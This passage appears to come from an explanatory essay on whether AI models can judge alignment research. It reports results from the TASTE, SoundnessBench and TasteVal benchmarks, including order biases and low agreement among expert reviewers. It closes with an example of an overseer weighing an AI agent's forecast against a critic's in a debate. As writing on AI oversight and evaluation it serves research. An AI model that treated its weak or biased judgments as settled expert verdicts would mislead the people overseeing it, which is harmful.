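Leike hoped to have AI do alignment research because he thought such research was easier to evaluate than to produce. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can evaluate proposals for such research. They asked models which proposal in each of 92 pairs experienced safety researchers preferred. They estimate that other experienced researchers would pick the preferred proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance.

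Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with the research. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. On 18 pairs of proposals that shared a prompt, removing the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points. More thinking raised Fable 5's score from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, but it did not reliably help the other models.

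The researchers who supplied the answers often disagreed too. Ten of them scored 135 AI-written proposals, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Their preferences matched those of researchers outside the pair 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards. Agreement rose only among those who were strongly confident, from 59% to 68%. The benchmark uses only strongly confident judgments with a large gap between the two scores. A reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web, so neither had a fair chance to reach a considered opinion.

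A low score on this test shows that a model disagrees with experts, which does not necessarily mean it is wrong about which research would succeed. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from 1,099 machine-learning proposals, but it also uses reviewers' ratings as the standard. Even so, there is little evidence that today's models can serve as critics of research proposals.

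Models do much better when they can see results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and let them design an experiment, read its outcome and design the next. A separate AI agent, the same for every model, wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task, although the uncertainty is wide (1.15 to 4.37). The two benchmarks differ in too many ways to compare directly, but a model that can quickly test an idea doesn't need to be good at judging it beforehand.

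A critic of the road charge often can't settle a dispute by pointing to a log. Suppose the agent says 5% of drivers will switch to the ring road and the critic says 25%. No log contains the answer, because the city has never charged drivers before. Figures from other cities may narrow the range, but if they don't settle the question, the overseer can only judge which side argued better. The debate is still useful because it shows the city that it needs traffic counters on the ring road before the charge begins. Within weeks of the start, the counters would show which figure was closer. A prediction about asthma admissions ten years from now can't be checked until then, however good the critic is.
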